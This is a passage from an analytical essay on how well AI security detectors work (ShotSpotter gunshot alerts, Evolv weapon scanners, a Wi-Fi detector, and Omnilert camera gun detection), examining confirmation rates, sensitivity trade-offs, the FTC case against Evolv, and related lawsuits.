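The 13% is probably too high in one respect, because a 911 call was enough to confirm a shooting. Callers had reported 89 of the 122 confirmed incidents in June 2023. If a loud firework set off an alert and someone who heard it called the police, the false alert would count as a "confirmed shooting." A call is weaker evidence than a shell casing because the caller is reporting the same sound the microphone picked up.

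Fireworks also provide a partial test of the company's explanation. BDS found that alerts in New York rise by 200–250% around July 4 and by 175–375% around New Year's Eve, and that the confirmation rate drops on those dates. This pattern would be odd if unconfirmed alerts were nearly all gunfire. Some people do fire guns into the air to celebrate, and overstretched officers may search less carefully on holidays, but the simplest explanation for much of the drop is that ShotSpotter mistakes fireworks for gunfire. The holiday figures are weaker evidence about an ordinary night in February, when fireworks are scarce and the confirmation rate was still only 9%.

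BDS also argues that confirmation rates are low in many cities, and that this undermines the company's suggestion that poor police work is to blame. Widespread low rates do make it harder to blame one careless department, but they would also occur if gunfire seldom left evidence, so the comparison can't settle whether the alerts were right.

SoundThinking attached recordings of unconfirmed alerts to its letter and said that even an untrained listener could tell they were gunshots. They may have been, but the company chose the recordings, and a few convincing examples can't establish what the thousands of others sounded like. A listener's opinion is also the same kind of judgment that produced the alerts.

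SoundThinking's argument about 911 calls is partly circular. The company says that 75–80% of shootings in New York go unreported to 911, so a missing call is weak evidence that an alert was wrong. Its *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* reaches a similar figure for Fayetteville, North Carolina, by counting alerts without a matching call. These made up 752 of 964 alerts, or 78%, and the company described all 752 as gunfire that police would otherwise not have known about. But an alert without a call is an unreported shooting only if the alert was correct. If 400 of the 752 had been backfires, the calculation would still have given 78%. Edgeworth's reports open with a Brookings estimate that 88% of gunfire goes unreported, which also comes from ShotSpotter data.

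### What other cities counted

In February 2023, San Jose, California, began testing a competing system from Flock Safety. San Jose appears to be the only city that requires its police to disclose such a system's accuracy, according to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024). Of the 123 alerts the system sent in its first four months, the city classed 50% as confirmed gunfire and 34% as confirmed false alarms. After Flock recalibrated the sensors in July 2023, 81% of alerts were confirmed as gunfire, 7% were false alarms, and 12% could not be determined.

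Separating the known false alarms from the doubtful cases gives a range for the precision:

| | Confirmed | Known to be false | Undetermined | Possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, ShotSpotter, June 2023 | 13% | 5% | 82% | 13–95% |
| San Jose, Flock, first four months | 50% | 34% | 16% | 50–66% |
| San Jose, Flock, after recalibration | 81% | 7% | 12% | 81–93% |

In San Jose, few enough alerts were doubtful for the figures to be useful. At least a third of the first version's alerts were wrong, and the recalibrated version was clearly better. But if Flock improved it by raising the threshold for an alert, the system probably also missed more real shots, which percentages of alerts don't measure.

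The cities, the products and possibly the standards of proof were different, so these figures don't show that Flock's system is six times as good as ShotSpotter. But if San Jose used physical evidence or witnesses much as New York did, its 81% makes it less plausible that gunfire leaves no evidence seven times out of eight.

Pittsburgh's figures look better than New York's mainly because the Pittsburgh City Controller defined a "productive" alert broadly. The controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) reports that 63% of ShotSpotter alerts from 2018 to 2023 were productive, compared with 61% of 911 calls about gunfire. Its definition included calls that officers closed as "no report needed." Burdelski (2025), in *ShotSpotter hastens police response but has little impact on arrests, audit finds*, explained the term much more narrowly, as meaning that responders made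 an arrest or filed a report.

That category covers 45% of the alerts. Another 25% were "unfounded," 16% led to a report and fewer than 1% led to an arrest. If "no report needed" often means that officers found nothing to record, then New York would have classified many of Pittsburgh's "productive" alerts as "unconfirmed." The 16% that led to a report is close to New York's 13%, so the two cities may have had fairly similar results but labeled them in opposite ways.

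The comparison with 911 calls is more informative because the same police department applied the same labels to both. Calls led to reports 14% of the time and were unfounded 24% of the time, almost the same as the alerts. On this evidence, a ShotSpotter alert in Pittsburgh is about as reliable as a 911 call about gunfire, which is respectable but far from 97% accurate. A city spokesperson told Burdelski that 93% of alerts have no matching 911 call and took this as proof that the system works, but it could equally mean that many of the alerts were false.

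### Three confirmation rates from one city

Fayetteville's results show how much a confirmation rate depends on which evidence is used. At the city's request, Gettleman and Kendall (2025) studied the system's first 18 months for Duke's Wilson Center in *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*. ShotSpotter covered three zones of about one square mile each, which the city had chosen for their high rates of gun violence.

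Officers there have to search the scene after an alert and log the result, even if they find nothing. Gettleman and Kendall counted an alert as confirmed if the log mentioned any casing, damage, gun, victim, witness, arrest or police report. By this measure, police confirmed 23.7% of the alerts without a matching 911 call (183 of 771) and 67.2% of those with one (137 of 204).

Gettleman and Kendall then tried other measures on the city's record of calls. Police had assigned an incident number to 17.8% of the alerts without a 911 call and 18.0% of the 911 calls without an alert. When they counted only incidents that matched an entry in the city's data on crimes against people, the figures fell to 1.5% for the alerts and 5.8% for the calls. The confirmation rate for alerts without a call was therefore 23.7%, 17.8% or 1.5%, depending on which proxy for a shooting they used. The last proxy is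 surely too strict, because much gunfire hits nobody and may never appear in a list of crimes against people.

Police found evidence of gunfire after 67.2% of alerts with a matching 911 call and 23.7% of alerts without one. Gettleman and Kendall, unlike New York's auditors, didn't count the call itself as confirmation. If every alert with a matching call was real gunfire, police found evidence after about two-thirds of those shootings. If they were equally likely to find it when nobody called, only about 35% of the alerts without a call would have been gunfire.

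That estimate is probably too low. People are more likely to call about a long exchange of fire or a wounded person, and such incidents also leave more evidence. If gunfire that nobody called about left evidence half as often as gunfire that someone did, the share of correct alerts would double to about 70%. Gettleman and Kendall found that many alerts without a call involved only a few rounds or were labeled only "probable gunfire," and that these produced less evidence. These alerts may have been wrong more often, since a single bang is easier to confuse with a firework, or they may have been correct but left less to find, since a single gunshot leaves at most one casing.

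Gettleman and Kendall concluded that they couldn't assess ShotSpotter's accuracy, and SoundThinking agreed. The company also complained that they had ignored the evidence officers collected, although Gettleman and Kendall had devoted a whole section to firearms, casings, property damage, witnesses and arrests.

### What a sound measurement would need

A proper test would use sounds whose cause is known. Police could fire guns into bullet traps at times and places that the company's reviewers don't know in advance, and mix in firecrackers, nail guns and backfiring engines. This would show how often the system misses gunshots and how often it mistakes other sounds for them. The 2018 live-fire test in Pittsburgh used only gunshots. Max argues that SoundThinking has largely skipped the validation testing and error-rate analysis that a forensic method needs. The company says it has published validation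 results.

However, test sounds can't measure precision in daily use, since that also depends on how many fireworks and backfires a neighborhood produces. A city would have to measure it by investigating real alerts more thoroughly than a patrol officer can at night. It could pick 200 at random, return in daylight to look for casings and bullet holes, collect private video and knock on doors. If investigators could settle every case, that sample would give the precision to within about seven percentage points. The city should choose the sample itself, since neither the recordings the company selects nor the clients' complaints are representative.

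Some cases would remain unsettled and belong in an "undetermined" category like San Jose's. Publishing all three shares lets readers calculate the detector's highest and lowest possible accuracy. It also holds the police accountable for their searches, because a large undetermined share means that the measurement failed, regardless of how the detector performed. Investigators should set the standard of proof beforehand, and they shouldn't count a 911 call from someone who only heard the bang as proof of gunfire.

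To count the shootings that ShotSpotter misses, an audit needs a separate list of shootings, drawn from hospital records, 911 calls and casings that officers happen to find. The Duke researchers in Durham came close to doing this when they checked serious incidents against the alerts. It would also help to check a sample of the sounds that the software and the reviewers dismissed, since some might be gunshots that nobody reported.

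Comparing gunshot alerts with 911 calls is useful because a city without the sensors would rely on callers. The comparison requires officers to do the same search and paperwork after both. Fayetteville had a detailed procedure for ShotSpotter alerts but none specifically for gunshot calls, so Gettleman and Kendall knew what officers found after the alerts but almost nothing about what they found after the calls. A city could fix this at little cost by having officers fill in the same short form after both.

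New York could then add a target for the sampled precision to its contract, alongside the existing target for misses. If the company had to meet both, sending out alerts for 165 extra fireworks would no longer help it.

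## Walk-through weapon scanners and the choice of sensitivity

Police who answer a gunshot alert often can't tell whether it was right. A guard at a school entrance can settle most scanner alerts with a quick search, because the student and the backpack are still there. This makes a scanner's precision fairly easy to measure. Evidence about misses is scarcer and comes from deliberate tests and from weapons found later.

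### How a scanner recognizes a weapon

A walk-through metal detector creates a weak, rapidly changing magnetic field between its two sides. The field drives small electric currents through any metal that passes, and those currents produce their own magnetic field. Iron and most kinds of steel also distort the field because they are magnetic. Coils in the detector pick up these disturbances, and an alarm sounds if they are large enough.

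The Evolv Express also relies on electromagnetic fields, but its software examines the pattern of the disturbance, or "signature," as well as its strength. Evolv publishes few details. The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Evolv Technology* (2023) includes an account from Conor Healy, who investigates the industry for the research group IPVM. As Healy understands it, Evolv took weapons and harmless objects through the scanner and labeled each one, so that machine learning could pick out the differences. According to Healy, customers get software updates, but the scanners don't keep learning while in use, contrary to what Evolv has implied.

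The scanners can detect only metal, however good their software is. The BBC reported that in 2021 Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, claimed the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives." This can't have been true of bombs without metal parts. A security manager at Oakland's airport, which used the scanners, warned a colleague that someone could carry a brick of C4 explosive through one without setting off an alarm, according to The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023).

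Many things in a school bag contain steel in amounts and shapes similar to a weapon's. Chromebooks, the cheap laptops that many schools hand out, frequently trigger alerts, which Healy attributes to their hinges. A ring binder has a metal spine, and a steel water bottle is a hollow cylinder like a gun barrel. Objects packed together also disturb the field together, so a laptop against a binder may produce a pattern that neither would alone.

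Knives have the opposite problem. A knife usually contains much less steel than a pistol, and its thin blade may disturb the field strongly or weakly depending on which way it is turned. Its signature can therefore look like that of a ruler or a binder spine. If a school wants the scanner to ignore binder spines, it will probably ignore some knives too. (A ceramic blade contains no metal, so an ordinary metal detector would miss it as well.)

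### When a reading should set off an alert

Because weapons and harmless objects produce overlapping readings, someone has to decide how weapon-like a reading must be before the scanner raises an alert. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a reading is among people with weapons than among people without them. Decision theory has a standard rule for the cutoff. Raise an alert when

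$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

where *p* is the base rate. The first fraction gives the odds against a weapon before the scan. A reading has to overcome those odds, but it needs to do so only partly if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 carries a weapon and that missing one is 100 times as bad as searching someone needlessly. The cutoff for the likelihood ratio is then 999 × 1/100, or about 10. A reading that comes from 30% of people with weapons and 2% of people without them has a ratio of 15, so the scanner should raise an alert. A reading that comes from 20% and 5% has a ratio of only 4, so the scanner should let the person through. At the cutoff, the chance of a weapon is only about 1 in 101, but the search is still just worth making because a miss would be 100 times as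 bad.

The right cutoff depends on the response to an alarm. If armed police came instead of a guard, and each false alarm did 50 times as much harm, the right cutoff would rise from 10 to 500.

Schools choose a sensitivity setting on an Evolv scanner rather than entering these quantities, which means accepting some trade-off between searches and misses, whether or not anyone has worked it out. No setting can separate two objects that give the scanner the same readings. If a small knife and a pencil case produce the same reading equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a scanner sensitive enough to catch the knife will also flag the pencil case. ABC 17 News' *Columbia Public Schools is aware of legal action against Evolv* reports that an Evolv representative who demonstrated the system at a Missouri high school said a higher sensitivity could pick up knives but would cause more false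 alarms.

### The test at a soccer stadium

The most detailed public evidence about misses comes from a 2021 exercise at a soccer stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, set up Evolv's scanners at the entrance to a match and sent testers through with weapons. The BBC reported in 2022, and again in *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*, that the scanners missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* reports that they also missed two small handguns. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, reports that they detected certain pistols only 92% of the time.

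Twenty-four walk-throughs is a small sample, and the 42% depends on which knives the testers brought. Healy says the scanners never detected some types of knife, so carrying more of those would have made the result worse. NCS4 probably used the second-highest sensitivity then available, as Healy recalled, so a school that chose a lower one to let laptops through should expect to miss more knives.

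Evolv's customers could not have learned this from the public version of the report. IPVM asked the university for its correspondence with Evolv, and the university accidentally included documents it had meant to withhold. According to Healy, the documents showed that Evolv's executives had gone through 14 rounds of drafts with NCS4 and removed material, including the results for knives and an evaluator's remark that the system detects only ferrous metals (those containing iron). The report also didn't disclose that Evolv had paid for the test, and The Intercept found that the company had promoted the result as "fully independent."

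Evolv said it had removed information for security reasons. A list of the knives its scanners miss would help anyone planning to bring one in, but Evolv could have told the public that the scanners miss many knives without saying which ones. NCS4's evaluators had recommended "full-transparency to potential customers."

The BBC later reported that another of Evolv's claims, that the British government had tested and approved its technology, was also false.

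### The stabbing in Utica

In March 2022 the school board in Utica, New York, spent about $4 million on Evolv scanners for 13 schools. On October 31 a student at Proctor High School walked through one of the scanners with a knife in his backpack and stabbed another student, Ehni Ler Htoo, in the head, neck, back and hand. The knife was seven inches long according to the FTC and more than nine according to the BBC, perhaps because only one of them counted the handle.

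According to The Intercept, an officer wearing a service revolver had walked through a scanner in Utica twice at a parents' night earlier that month without setting it off. When the school authorities asked Evolv about this, Evolv told them to turn the sensitivity to the highest setting. A scanner then identified a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb.

The FTC instead says that school officials raised the sensitivity *after* the stabbing. Both accounts could be right if different schools changed their scanners at different times. The order matters because if Proctor's scanner was already at its highest setting on October 31, no sensitivity setting would have caught the knife.

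KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the false alarm rate doubled to 50% after the increase that the FTC describes. This must mean that half of the students set off an alarm, because if it meant that half of the alarms were wrong, the other half would have found real weapons. In a school of 1,000 students, guards would have 500 bags to search before class. At 30 seconds each, that would take one guard more than four hours, or eight guards about half an hour without a break.

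The district paid another $250,000 to replace Proctor's scanners with ten ordinary metal detectors. The other 12 schools kept their scanners because the district couldn't afford to replace them. By the time the BBC spoke to the superintendent, Brian Nolan, staff in those schools had found three more knives, all because someone had reported them. Nolan concluded that the system "truly, truly does not find knives," which is too strong as a general statement, since the scanners found more than half of the large knives in Columbus. He was also unusually free to criticize the purchase because he had taken over only ten days before the attack. But the scanners did miss the three knives, and such misses normally go unnoticed. The wounded student has since sued the city, the district and Evolv, according to Undark.

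### The Federal Trade Commission's case

On November 26, 2024, the FTC filed a complaint against Evolv in federal court, along with a settlement the company had already signed. All five commissioners voted to file. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed the Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings without anyone having to take them out. It also challenged Evolv's claims that the scanner was faster and more accurate than a metal detector, gave fewer false alarms and cut labor costs by 70%. A second charge concerned the stadium test, which Evolv had advertised as independent without disclosing that it had helped design the test and edit the report.

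Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarized the first charge as a problem of sensitivity. The FTC alleged that the Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. Higher settings could detect them more reliably, but they raised the false positive rate to as much as 50% and removed much of the advantage over a metal detector. Evolv's advertising had in effect combined the detection rate of a high setting with the convenience of a low one.

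A judge signed the settlement on December 5. The order, part of the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), permanently bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labor costs or test results unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice. The offer covered schools that had signed between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023, but not those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. If Utica's contract dates from March 2022, when its board made the purchase, the district at the center of the complaint signed too early to qualify.

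Evolv (2024) disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It stressed that it had paid nothing, that the offer affected about 237 of its 5,323 scanners, and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. The company is right that a settlement proves nothing about the allegations, which no court tested. But the lack of a payment isn't evidence in Evolv's favor because, as Ferguson explained, the FTC brought the case under a provision that hasn't allowed it to recover money since a Supreme Court decision in 2021. It is also hard to see how a complaint about missed guns and knives doesn't challenge effectiveness. Evolv could say that the FTC didn't allege the scanners were useless, but that would be a much weaker defense than the one it made.

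### Speed, cost and the case for the scanners

Speed has been Evolv's main selling point over metal detectors. George said the system could scan 1,000 students in 15 minutes, and for years the company advertised it as ten times faster. Healy says Evolv never explained where this figure came from, and that the speed of any checkpoint depends heavily on staffing and how thoroughly guards search.

The choice of sensitivity also depends on false alarms. Cera and Koppelman report in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that Dorchester County, Maryland, recorded 145,460 scans over seven months. Of these, 33,515 raised an alert and 123 led to a weapon. At that rate, 1,000 students would set off about 230 alerts. To clear them in 15 minutes at 30 seconds per search, a school would need eight guards. With fewer, the line would slow down or the guards would search less carefully.

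In the Hemet school district in California, students were looping back through the scanner two or three times. An Evolv manager advised staff that they only had to "clear the threat(s)" and didn't need to work out what had set off the alarm. That would speed up the line, but a guard who doesn't know what caused an alarm has less reason to be sure it was harmless.

Schools have found other ways to keep the line moving. Some send laptops around the scanner on a conveyor belt, as Evolv has suggested. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, students hold their Chromebooks above their heads (Blad, 2026, *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*). These measures reduce false alarms but bring back some of the unpacking the scanners were supposed to eliminate. A student could also hide a blade inside a binder that goes around the scanner.

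Staff often cost more than the scanners. Utah's Granite School District paid $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for guards, so the guards would account for nearly 80% of the cost over four years. An ordinary metal detector costs at most about $10,000, according to Undark, while an Evolv scanner can cost tens of thousands.

Many users still prefer Evolv, and their reasons are more modest and more plausible than its old advertising. Bryan DalPorto, who directs security for the schools of Niagara Falls, New York, told Cera and Koppelman that metal detectors "just beep," whereas Evolv's tablet shows a guard where to look. In Madera, California, the safety director had officers carry a wide range of weapons through the scanners before trusting them. He was satisfied, while accepting that some small knives would get through on lighter settings. In Alexandria, Virginia, 84% of nearly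 1,900 people who answered a survey after a pilot disagreed that screening took too long. (Cera and Koppelman's publisher has a sister fund that held Evolv shares at the time.)

Healy, one of the company's harshest critics, accepts much of this. He describes weapon scanners as "a somewhat smarter version of metal detectors" that catch many weapons and may give fewer false alerts on phones. But he doubts that they make a building safer than metal detectors would. Nobody outside the company seems to have tested the two side by side. IPVM asked to test the Express, but Evolv refused.

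Some districts also report finding fewer weapons. Alexandria's weapon-related incidents fell by 71% during its pilot, and in Prince William County, Virginia, discoveries of weapons other than guns fell by 72% in the first year. Deterrence is a reasonable explanation, because scanners should have increased the number of weapons found if students had kept bringing as many. But these are year-to-year comparisons that don't include similar schools without scanners, and weapon counts in a single district can vary a lot by chance.

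The FTC's case has done little to slow Evolv's sales. Blad reports that only five of the 65 districts that could cancel asked to do so. This is some evidence of satisfaction, especially since the offer excluded schools that had bought more scanners after trying them, which were probably among the happiest customers. But canceling brought no refund of past payments, and a district that canceled would have had to buy something else or explain to parents why it was removing a security measure. The FTC counted more than 800 schools with Evolv scanners in 2024, and by early 2026 the company claimed more than 1,500 school buildings. It added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

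Legislation could increase demand further. In March 2026, Georgia's House passed a bill to require weapon detection at the entrances of all public schools, although ordinary metal detectors would also satisfy it. That same month, police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old after an AI detector found a loaded handgun in his backpack. Such cases show that the scanners can catch guns, but not how many they miss. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well commercial systems work in schools or anywhere else. Evolv now words its claims more carefully. Its page about the "Screened by Evolv" seal describes technology designed to "help identify potential weapons" and leaves responsibility for the outcome to the venue.

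### The New York subway pilot

In 2024 New York City tried Evolv scanners in its subway. EFF gives the results as 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. If each knife set off one alert, there were 130 alerts, and about 9% of them found a weapon. Dorchester's schools did far worse:

| | Dorchester County schools | New York subway |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 145,460 | 2,749 |
| Alerts | 33,515 | 130 |
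| Weapons found | 123 | 12 |
| Scans that raised an alert | 23% | 4.7% |
| Alerts that found a weapon | 1 in 272 | 1 in 11 |

Two differences contribute about equally to the gap. Guards found a weapon in 1 of every 229 scans in the subway, compared with 1 in 1,183 in the schools, so the base rate was probably higher in the subway. The subway's false positive rate was also about five times lower, at 4.3% compared with 23%. Subway passengers may carry fewer laptops and binders than students do, or the city may have chosen a lower sensitivity. A lower sensitivity would also make the scanners miss more weapons, but nobody counted the misses.

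The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers, called the pilot "objectively a failure" because of its false positives, according to the AI Incident Database. That seems too harsh. The 4.3% false positive rate is low compared with the school figures, and ten unnecessary bag checks for each knife found could be acceptable if the checks were brief and polite. EFF makes the stronger objection that alerts lead officers to expect an armed person, which can get an unarmed person hurt. It is also unclear how useful it was to find the 12 knives, since some people carry a knife for work.

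The pilot was too small to show whether the scanners would catch guns. If 1 passenger in 5,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had a more than 50% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans.

### A Wi-Fi detector at Hempfield

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania piloted a newer kind of detector that doesn't require people to walk through a gate, but had deactivated it by mid-November 2026. The system, Wi-AI, comes from CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes small sensors near the entrances that measure how people and their belongings change how Wi-Fi signals bounce around. The software looks for patterns it has learned to associate with weapons and can alert staff by text or email.

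Wi-AI uses a different proxy but confused much the same objects. After months of testing, it still had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI its main security system. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local television station.

Even 95% would have been a poor target, since it would have meant about 50 false alarms a day for every 1,000 students. A guard at a walk-through scanner can stop the student on the spot, while staff who got a text from Wi-AI might first have to find the student in a crowded hallway.

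CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency" and said that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment. That counts in the company's favor, and it also protected the school, which found the problem before relying on the detector and will get its money back. Utica found out after a stabbing and, according to Healy, got no refund. Holtzman remains open to testing the technology again.

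Hempfield Area School District is keeping OpenGate, a walk-through detector that its secondary schools have used for two years, at its high school. The district is adding detectors at all five of its elementary schools for $121,000, which a federal safety grant covers, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026).

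## Cameras that look for guns

Walk-through scanners need gates, a line and guards to search bags. Gun-detecting software needs none of these because it runs on ordinary security cameras, which 93% of American schools already have, according to federal data cited by SecurityInfoWatch. This makes it fairly cheap. Baltimore County, Maryland, has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert, The Baltimore Banner reports. That is about $5,300 a year for each of its 165 schools. But the software can only detect a visible gun, and many school shooters keep theirs hidden until just before they fire.

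### From video to a score

The software runs object detection on frames from the video, drawing a box around each thing it recognizes and labeling it, for example, "person," "dog" or "gun." Each label has a confidence score. If an object near a person scores above the threshold for a gun, Omnilert's software sends the image to the company's monitoring staff, who can forward it to the school's security personnel, according to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). ZeroEyes works similarly. A spokesperson told Undark that the screens in its operations center stay blank until the software identifies a gun, so nobody there watches live video.

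In Musa's CNN report *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Omnilert chief executive Dave Fraser says the company's software detects a visible gun in less than a second and usually starts an emergency response in under 20 seconds.

The threshold has to be strict because the software examines so many images. If it checked one frame per second from 7,000 cameras, day and night, it would examine about 600 million frames a day. If it mistook something for a gun in one frame out of a million, it would raise about 600 false alarms a day.

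Tracking an object over several frames, as Omnilert does, removes some of these errors, such as those caused by a momentary glint or blur. If mistakes in different frames were independent, an error that occurs once in 1,000 frames would occur three times in a row only once in a billion. But a phone held at the same angle looks much the same from one frame to the next, so the software will probably repeat its mistake.

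### What makes an object look like a gun

Distance matters because it limits how much of the gun appears in the image. The number of pixels along its length is roughly

$$n = \frac{N \, L \sin\theta}{2d\tan(\phi/2)}$$

where *N* is the width of the image in pixels, *L* the length of the gun, *d* its distance, *θ* the angle between the barrel and the camera's line of sight, and *φ* the width of the camera's view in degrees. Take a camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 90-degree view, and a pistol 20 centimeters long, seen from the side. At 10 meters the pistol is about 19 pixels long, and at 30 meters about 6. If the barrel points within 30 degrees of the camera, these numbers fall by at least half. The shooter's hand also covers part of the gun, and poor light and motion blur smear the rest. A pistol six pixels long may look just like a phone.

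When an object is unclear, the software relies more on its surroundings, especially the hand holding it. For example, Maryland's Inspector General for Education attributed the false alarm over a bag of chips at Kenwood High School to the position and angle of a student's hand. The student was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle. Omnilert also blamed the lighting on the bag, whose shiny surface may have looked like metal.

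According to a lawsuit, the software gave this image a 90% probability of showing a gun. The score depends partly on how common guns were in the images the software learned from. Suppose half of those images showed guns and the scores were accurate for them. A score of 90% would then have a likelihood ratio of 9. If only 1 in 10,000 objects that people hold outside a school is a gun, the odds that an object with a 90% score is a gun are 9 to 9,999, or about 1 in 1,100. Omnilert may correct its scores for the rarity of guns, but few alerts in Baltimore County have needed a police response, so a high score is probably weaker evidence than it sounds.

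The student was Black, and his grandfather suspected racial bias. The inspector general's office found none, reasoning that the software focuses on a moving object and doesn't consider race or gender. ZeroEyes says its platform carries no risk of bias because it doesn't use facial recognition or store biometric data. But software that never receives a person's race could still make more mistakes with dark skin if, for example, a dark object stands out less clearly against the hand. Ruling this out would require comparing false alarm rates for people with different skin tones, and the Baltimore Banner's account of the investigation describes no such comparison.

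### What the Baltimore County figures measure

The inspector general's report, released in November 2025, has unusually detailed figures on how such a system performs in daily use. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. The rest went to the school system as alerts, and fewer than 1% of those alerts between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. If both figures cover the same period, every 25,000 flags led to about 1,000 alerts and fewer than 10 police notifications.

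The Kenwood lawsuit cites the report to support its claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this doesn't follow, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert for a toy gun correctly detects the proxy, a gun-like shape, even though nobody is in danger. So does an alert for a police officer's drawn pistol. If 300 of every 1,000 alerts showed toys, props or officers' guns, the software would have been right about the object in at least 30% of alerts, even though the police would have been needed for less than 1% of them.

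However, some of the 1% of alerts that reached the police were false too. In November 2025, a few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School. Officers searched the school and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The lawsuit misdescribes what the 1% measures, but it is probably right that hardly any alerts involved a real threat.

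The software's false positive rate, by contrast, must be tiny. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If there were 5,000, the software flagged about 125,000 objects in two years. At one frame per second from 7,000 cameras, that is one flag for every 3.5 million frames. This makes the software look better than it is, since many frames show empty hallways. Even with such a low rate, most alerts can be useless, as with the invented scanner.

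The number of cameras is uncertain. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) reports over 7,000, while The Baltimore Banner reports 9,500, citing the inspector general's report. The district may have added cameras, or one figure may include cameras that don't run the software. A more important unknown is how many alerts showed real guns, replicas, officers' weapons and other objects. The county could publish these counts, which should take little extra work because its safety staff already look at the images.

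### The shooting at Antioch High School

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old girl and wounding others before he killed himself. The district had installed Omnilert's software at all its schools the year before, for about $1 million. The software was running that day but didn't detect the gun.

Omnilert told WPLN News that the school ran the software on only about a quarter of its cameras. One was in the cafeteria but pointed at a different part of the room. The company believes the student kept the gun hidden until he started shooting. The district gave a somewhat different explanation, that he was too far from the cameras. No software can detect a gun that is outside the picture, but if the gun was in the picture and too small to recognize, the failure exposed a limit of this product that a buyer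 would want to know about.

The same cafeteria camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their guns. Omnilert says this shows that the system was "fully functional." The alert shows that the software was running and could recognize a gun in that room, but not how reliably it would have recognized a pistol that was farther away or visible only for a moment.

Chad Marlow, a senior policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union, told CNN that such systems have "zero chance of actually preventing a school shooting," because attackers usually keep their guns hidden until shortly before they use them. He is probably right about attacks as short as the one at Antioch, where the shooting lasted 17 seconds.

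But "zero chance" is too strong. In March 2023 an attacker killed six people at the Covenant School, about 10 miles from Antioch. Sean Braisted, a spokesperson for the Nashville district, said the software would have sent an alert in that attack and in others where an intruder comes from outside or walks the halls with a weapon in view. Such an alert could give a school time to lock its doors, but it would have to arrive well before the first 911 call to make much difference. David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings, says he has never seen one "where there was a lack of notification," according to Landymore's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*.

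After the shooting, the district put Omnilert's software on more cameras and added Evolv scanners at all its middle and high schools. Omnilert now recommends running the software on every eligible camera where feasible.

### Lawsuits over misses and false alarms

On May 1, 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student whom the gunman shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that installed the system. According to Security Business's *Legal Brief* (2026), Henin alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known that its software could miss guns because of camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility, but did not adequately warn schools. He also accuses the installer of negligence in positioning and configuring the cameras. The complaint quotes advertising that promised "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired." It also cites Omnilert's claim that such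 software could have mitigated or prevented the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, in which 17 people died.

The failure-to-warn claim may be the most important one, because Omnilert could lose on it even if the software worked as designed. The company blames the district's decision about which cameras to use, which is a good answer to the charge that the software malfunctioned but is less convincing if the district didn't understand how much a quarter of the cameras would leave uncovered. Henin's lawyers point out that after the shooting, Omnilert reportedly removed references to reliability from its website and added disclosures about possible false alerts. This may not help them much, since courts generally don't admit later improvements as proof of liability. No court has ruled on the allegations.

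In November 2026, four Baltimore County students sued Omnilert over the opposite error, the false alarm at Kenwood. A company that mainly feared suits like Henin's would lower the alert threshold, while one that feared suits over false alarms would raise it. The fear of missing a gun may well be stronger, since a miss can lead to claims over several deaths.

A different threshold would probably not have prevented either incident. If Omnilert's account of Antioch is right, the gun was not visible on camera before the shooting began. Suppressing the Kenwood alert would have required a threshold above 90%, which could have made the software miss many real pistols. Omnilert and its customers could meet the plaintiffs' demands without changing the threshold. Henin's case concerns disclosure and camera placement. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*,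 the Kenwood students want a court to bar the county from using the software until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

### Real detections and missing tests

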